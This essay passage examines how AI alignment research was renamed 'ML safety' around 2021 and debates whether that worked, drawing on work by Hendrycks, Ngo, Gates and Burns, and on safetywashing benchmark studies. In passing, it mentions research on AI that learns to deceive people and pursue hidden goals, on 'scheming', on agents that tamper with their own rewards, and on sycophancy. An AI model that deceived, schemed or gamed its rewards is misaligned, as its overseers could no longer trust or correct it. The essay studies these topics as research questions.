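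He said that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", they had left existential risks implicit, hinted at them, or written "permanent catastrophe". He said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could reduce existential risk. He went through the paper's problems and explained how each one related to existential risk, except for proxy gaming, where he wrote only "Obvious."

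Hendrycks also criticised the older community. He said it would have to stop sneering at people whose work was useful for both near-term and long-term safety, and welcome excellent researchers who didn't post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism. He had himself gone into AI to reduce existential risk, on the advice of somebody who later worked at Open Philanthropy, when he might have become a trader and donated his earnings. He chose deep learning for his doctorate when most safety researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning.

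Hendrycks wrote on public websites, under his own name, that he and his co-authors had chosen their words for the audience and left out some of their motives. He also said he hoped that work on familiar risks would lead researchers to less familiar ones.

The evidence is weak for any further inference, such as that the authors meant to mislead or cared about present-day harms only as bait. Hendrycks argued that the problems mattered in both the short and the long term, and the paper offers reasons for working on them that hold up without any mention of extinction. His explanation also doesn't establish what each co-author believed. He wrote "we" about the wording, but "I" about his plan for winning over the field.

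Effective altruists could read both versions and the reasons for the difference, but an academic who read only the paper had no way to know that a second version existed, and was unlikely to come across it in an alignment newsletter or on the Effective Altruism Forum. Critics can also object to the word "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* argues that members of the AI safety community often speak and act in ways that don't fit the simple idea that the field covers every effort to prevent harm from AI.

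### The Center for AI Safety

The paper's appendix includes a community strategy for how the field might grow. Like the appendix's risk framework, the strategy borrows some of its language from the military. Under "force management", it proposes training people who could put safety measures into advanced systems. It also calls for a lasting research community, shared standards, and partnerships between universities, companies and governments. It concludes that success depends on a large and capable research community, whichever problems turn out to matter most.

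Hendrycks did much of this through the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit he runs. Its main tools were a course, workshops, prizes and a newsletter. Conferences already used workshops and prizes to reward work on new subjects, so these suited his plan to make safety prestigious. They also let researchers take part in the field without joining a forum or asking existing members to vouch for them.

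The center's ML Safety Course consists of videos and review questions. Hendrycks had drawn heavily on the theory of industrial accidents, which appealed to at least one person who had worked with it. This person, an oil and gas engineer with no work experience in machine learning, finished the course and especially valued its use of safety engineering. He was in a training programme for alignment researchers at the time, so he wasn't a typical recruit from the academic mainstream.

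In June 2022, nine months after the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and his collaborators openly took up the subject of extinction in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a paper that supplemented the "Pragmatic AI Safety" posts. It states that much AI safety research is motivated by reducing existential risk, and criticises the literature for lacking a well-grounded discussion of it. It also offers researchers a form, the X-Risk Sheet, for analysing how their own safety papers bear on the risk, a step the 2021 paper had left to the reader.

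In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement for the general public, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent machine-learning professors signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, a student who took the course out of interest in anomaly detection could look up who ran it and find the word "extinction", which the 2021 paper had left out.

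## Whether the renaming worked, and what it cost

Hendrycks wanted a much larger field, so he would judge the name "ML safety" by how many people it brought in. Others care more about what the newcomers work on, or whether they know whose ideas they are taking up. So people could agree about everything that happened after 2021 and still disagree about whether the renaming worked.

### Speaking the audience's language

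Recruiters think AI safety needs thousands of researchers, so they should use words that potential researchers already know and offer them problems they can start on.

Gates (2022) came to a similar conclusion in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* Gates and Collin Burns asked ML researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety, and the three that effective altruists were fond of got the lowest ratings. Gates and Burns recommended more short technical introductions, more collections of problems that ML researchers could start on immediately, and more published papers to send them.

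A recruiter can admit that such introductions leave a lot out. In the LessWrong comments on the study, one reader suggested that people who start from uncontroversial ideas might be more open to arguments about existential risk a year later, or even come up with those arguments on their own.

### What Ngo thinks the translation lost

Richard Ngo considers the whole effort a significant mistake. His February 2026 post, *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, describes two groups who think with different sets of concepts, or ontologies. Machine-learning researchers traditionally gave an agent its goal by choosing its reward function, the rule that scores what it does. Even telling an AI in plain English what you want didn't fit this scheme. Neither did *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation, such as whether people are testing it.

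Alignment researchers tried to put their ideas into the other group's terms, mostly with disappointing results by Ngo's account.

| Idea | Version for machine-learning researchers | Ngo's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A trained system may end up with a goal nobody intended | "Goal misgeneralization" | Made some alignment researchers more confused |
| Systems with very different goals would all want power and resources | MIRI's paper "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" | Not very useful, especially beside MIRI's other work |
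| People will have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are | OpenAI's research on "weak-to-strong generalization" | Unpromising from the start |
| A model can use facts from its training that aren't in front of it | Owain Evans's "out-of-context reasoning" | Less sure, since it has led to interesting experiments |
| AGI could learn to deceive people and pursue its own goals | Ngo's own paper on alignment "from a deep learning perspective" | Worth much less than he used to think |

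Ngo objects to the new name "goal misgeneralization" because it makes sense only if there is a good definition of correct generalization, and he thinks the real problem is that nobody has one. Suppose a program is trained on a game in which it has to fetch a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is moved, the program still runs to the right. "Fetch the coin" and "run to the right" fitted every training example equally well, so the training alone didn't make either lesson the correct one, even though it is natural to say that the program learned the wrong one.

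Weak-to-strong generalization is a closer test of the recruiters' strategy. In this research, a weaker model, standing in for people, labels the training data for a stronger one, and the researchers check whether the stronger model outperforms it. Burns, who had tested the readings with Gates, led the work with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. One commenter on Ngo's post saw the project as an explicit attempt to frame alignment so that ML researchers could contribute, and agreed with Ngo that it hadn't worked out. Ngo believes that Sutskever had turned to alignment largely because of a talk at OpenAI about situational awareness, a concept nobody had reframed in ML terms for him.

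Ngo says Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, pushed hard for engagement with mainstream ML researchers. He would rather have protected alignment ideas from those researchers until the ideas were better developed. He grants that ML researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better acquainted with earlier work.

Ngo's account also weakens his case. He says that the alignment concepts won in the end because they described language models better, and that mainstream researchers now talk about instructions and situational awareness, though in a muddled way. If so, the ideas survived translation with some delay and loss of clarity, and Ngo doesn't estimate how much.

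He then argues that much of today's alignment community is stuck with vague concepts of its own, such as "scheming" and "P(doom)", a person's estimated probability of catastrophe. He mainly blames what he calls "EA safety", meaning most company safety teams and the organisations around Open Philanthropy, and to a lesser degree "LW safety", the people closer to LessWrong. These are membership labels, since he defines them by affiliation. One commenter worried that they would polarise people along group lines, and another said that researchers who study scheming don't think about it as crudely as Ngo suggests.

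### Whose ideas and whose money

Critics outside the older community object that a neutral name obscures where a project came from. A professor who takes up "ML safety" may be helping a movement whose beliefs she has never examined, with money from donors who hold those beliefs. These critics have in mind people like Ahmed's professors, who thought of Bankman-Fried's money as just another grant.

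*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) connects the field's focus on existential risk to rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. It reports that many people who work on safe AI without accepting these ideas are uneasy about the association, and that some critics question whether the "AI safety" community contributes anything of its own. The paper calls the resulting atmosphere "divisive and sometimes unhealthy".

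Since the 2021 paper disclosed its funding, the critics have a better case about the ideas than about the money.

Some insiders share the worry. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Ngo told the interviewer that the field was too concerned with gaining power. His examples included raising large sums, seeking influence in companies and governments, and favoring people who worry about AI risk when awarding jobs and grants. He thought this had made many outsiders deeply distrustful.

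The suggestion to introduce people to uncontroversial ideas first also alarmed a reader of the study, who wanted the community to choose arguments because they are true, not because they persuade. The commenter who made the suggestion replied that it didn't involve saying anything untrue and that they would be happy for a sceptic to use the same method on them, but they removed a mention of propaganda. The method is fair to people who can tell where the argument is heading, but most readers of the 2021 paper couldn't.

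### A boundary drawn too narrowly

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have a different complaint, which is that the new name kept the old boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they distinguish three conceptions of the field:

- On the *Safety Conception*, a project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.
- On the *Catastrophic Conception*, it belongs if it concerns catastrophes from future systems.
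- On the *Engineering Conception*, it belongs if it applies the methods of safety engineering.

Many researchers would say they accept the first, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they often act on one of the others. They cite the 2021 definition of ML safety as one example because it emphasizes long-term and extreme risks.

"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" argues that the Safety Conception better explains what existing safety research has in common. Research on resisting attacks or interpreting models applies to present systems as much as future ones, and has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data.

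Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think it would do more to reduce harm. If two papers report much the same experiments on a current model, and only one claims that the results will carry over to more dangerous systems, then only that paper counts as AI safety on the Catastrophic Conception. But the people who make that claim will mostly be those who already worry about catastrophe. "AI safety" would then work as a membership label, and whether the same experiments counted as part of the field would depend on the author's circle. They give no data on how often this happens.

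They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, and they want companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Someone might object that work on catastrophe would then lose priority. They reply that it would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it wouldn't.

Their argument about reducing harm is weaker than it looks. They compare communities that restrict which projects count to an imagined one that chooses projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent. The imagined community is bound to do better, but a broader definition might not produce it, since researchers with a broad definition can still follow fashion and funding.

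Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh similarly conclude, from a count of papers, that peer-reviewed safety research is mostly a continuation of ordinary engineering safety. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of published research for papers that mentioned AI along with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own rewards, and contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

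The search terms partly explain this result, because a search for "robust" returns many papers on noise. The review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as its authors acknowledge. Papers are also a poor guide to motives in this field, because some authors deliberately kept existential risk implicit. A count would record "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" as a paper about reliability and attacks, whatever Hendrycks's motives were.

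### Which readings researchers liked

Gates and Burns seem to have published the only direct test of these ideas. They paid randomly chosen authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences to complete a survey that included the readings. About 28 people rated each reading from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

| Overall place | Reading | Author | Stage in the reading order |
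|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "More Is Different for AI" | Jacob Steinhardt | 2 |
| 2= | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Vael Gates | 6 |
| 2= | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Sam Bowman | 1 |
| 4= | "Frequent Arguments about Alignment" | John Schulman | 7 |
| 4= | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Stuart Russell | 1 |
| 6 | "Current Work in AI Alignment" | Paul Christiano | 5 |
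| 7 | "Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning" | Ajeya Cotra | 4 |
| 8 | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Joe Carlsmith | 3 |

The order near the top is uncertain. On the question of how much people liked each reading, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4. A commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would turn up about 29% of the time even if researchers in general liked the two equally. (The calculation treated the raters as two separate groups, although the same people rated both.)

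In their written answers, the researchers often asked to hear from AI researchers, wanted empirical evidence, and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk. Recruiters can take this as support for the renaming. Steinhardt, who had co-written both papers that presented safety to the mainstream, ranked first, and the more philosophical Carlsmith ranked last.

Commenters offered less encouraging explanations. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, so perhaps the researchers preferred them because they contained so little of the safety argument. That would be another form of the loss of content that Ngo described. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, since it focused on alignment and existential risk throughout and still did well. But it reported what other ML researchers thought, and the participants knew that Gates was running the survey. Gates doubted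 that knowing this made much difference, because they had been quite willing to criticise.

The researchers also saw the authors' names. One reader suspected that people call an argument insightful when they respect the author and speculative when they don't, and proposed repeating the study with the names swapped.

Familiar vocabulary wasn't enough, since Cotra's piece had "modern deep learning" in its title and ranked seventh. Nobody tested the same text with "alignment" in one copy and "ML safety" in the other, which would have isolated the effect of the name. One person wondered how "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" would have scored, but it wasn't among the readings. A field needs more than enjoyable readings to grow, and Gates and Burns didn't ask whether the readings had changed anyone's mind or research.

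### Insularity after the renaming

The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* took place between March 2023 and February 2024, at least 18 months after the ML safety paper. The interviewer asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Eight people said it was too insular, and they had different things in mind:

- Two thought it had dismissed researchers in AI ethics too quickly, although the two groups want many of the same things, such as independent audits.
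- Two wanted more contact with universities.
- Two thought its computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines.
- Two complained of jargon that puts newcomers off, such as "x-risk" and "HPMOR", the abbreviation for Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

Holly Elmore, an advocate of pausing AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way. Four interviewees also thought that some prominent voices put people off with extreme or strange views. David Krueger, by contrast, thought the community was too afraid of sentences like "AI might take over", which get attention and express the concern clearly.

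The interviewer counted only people who raised a point, so the other nine may have agreed about insularity. But everyone in the sample already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so these are insiders' guesses about how outsiders react. Nobody from MIRI was available. The name "ML safety" gave the older community no reason to change how it talked, and the interviews do show that the old vocabulary was still in use, and still causing complaints, well after the new one arrived.

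### Growth, ChatGPT and the name

The field has grown greatly. Applications to MATS have risen sharply, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of peer-reviewed safety papers had been increasing since 2016. A recruiter might credit the new name with some of this growth.

The timing makes the claim very hard to check. ChatGPT appeared 14 months after the 2021 paper, and stronger models have followed. Each gave researchers both a reason to worry about AI and something to experiment on. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute part of the growth they found to the spread of deep learning. MATS is weak evidence that the new name worked in any case, because it recruits heavily from the older community's circles.

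Safety had also entered the mainstream conferences before Hendrycks and his co-authors published. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (May 2021) describes workshops and panels on AI safety as a regular part of NeurIPS, ICML and the AAAI conference. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have contributed to that, but so may the progress of machine learning since 2016.

To separate the effect of the name from that of the models, you would need a comparison group that ChatGPT affected and the renaming didn't. AI ethics might work. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety papers rose from 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024 while ethics papers rose from 100 to 400. If safety would otherwise have grown as fast as ethics, it would have reached 400 papers anyway, and 600 is 1.5 times that. The renaming might explain some of the difference, but so might anything else specific to safety, such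 as its donors and the companies' hiring.

Even a good comparison would count papers by the words they use, so the count could rise without any increase in safety research. Robustness researchers could start writing "safety" in their abstracts without changing what they do. Hendrycks and Woodside were hoping for something like this when they brought research on backdoors under the new name.

### Safetywashing

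Relabelling does more damage when the work underneath mainly makes AI more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title word for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. They tested how easily this could happen with the field's own benchmarks:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions.
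2. They combined the scores into one number per model, using the weighted sum along which the models differed most. This sum captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by this number, ranked them again by a safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed.

The measure is Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT.

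| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer, used as a test of alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
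| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

On the last two benchmarks, the more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues also give an example of a developer presenting capability as safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some straightforward questions whose answers are in the text, but only as a contrast to its ambiguous questions. Google DeepMind reported scores on the straightforward questions as a safety result.

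A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems have fewer random accidents, so some gains on these benchmarks may be real improvements in safety. But they argue that those gains would have come anyway as capability improved. They therefore propose defining AI safety, for machine-learning research, as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

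This definition divides the field differently from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, which classifies a project by its aim. Training a model on human preferences to reduce harm is safety research by its aim, but it would be unlikely to pass a test of separability. Much research on bias meets both definitions, although the older safety community often left such work to AI ethics.

Hendrycks is a co-author of the paper, and its criterion is close to the one he proposed with Woodside in 2022. Alignment and scalable oversight, which he had already criticised as research areas, did badly in the tests. But Ren and colleagues published their code, so sceptics can rerun the analysis. They didn't test whether the renaming had made safetywashing more common.

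Their models are now old, and later studies have found a different problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The three benchmarks that most of the models completed ranked the same 18 models differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B did best on a test of whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but worst at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, where it called almost everything unsafe.

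R-Judge asks a model to label 571 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and *recall* (the share of unsafe records the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that produced usable verdicts, though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

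As with the Brier score, whether R-Judge seemed to measure safety or capability depended on the metric. A model's general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with how well it balanced both kinds of verdict, but only 0.16 with how well it recognised harmless records. Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who ran each model once and call their analysis exploratory. They also show how easily a small sample can mislead, since an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks across seven models (a correlation of −0.64) disappeared when they tested 18 (0.02).

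*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, using a definition of safety as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. It found that 81% tested only for dangers somebody had already specified, and 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, so a reader couldn't tell from the headline scores alone whether a model was occasionally rude or occasionally helped a terrorist.

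*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, gives some support for treating safety as a separate subject. It finds that improvements in capability and safety only partly go together, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general progress would predict.

The label "safety" is still less informative about what a benchmark measures than "reasoning" or "mathematics". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks by the concept each claims to test. Models that did well on one benchmark for a given capability usually did well on others for the same capability, but this pattern did not hold for the safety benchmarks. The researchers don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because many safety concepts may cover several things that vary independently.
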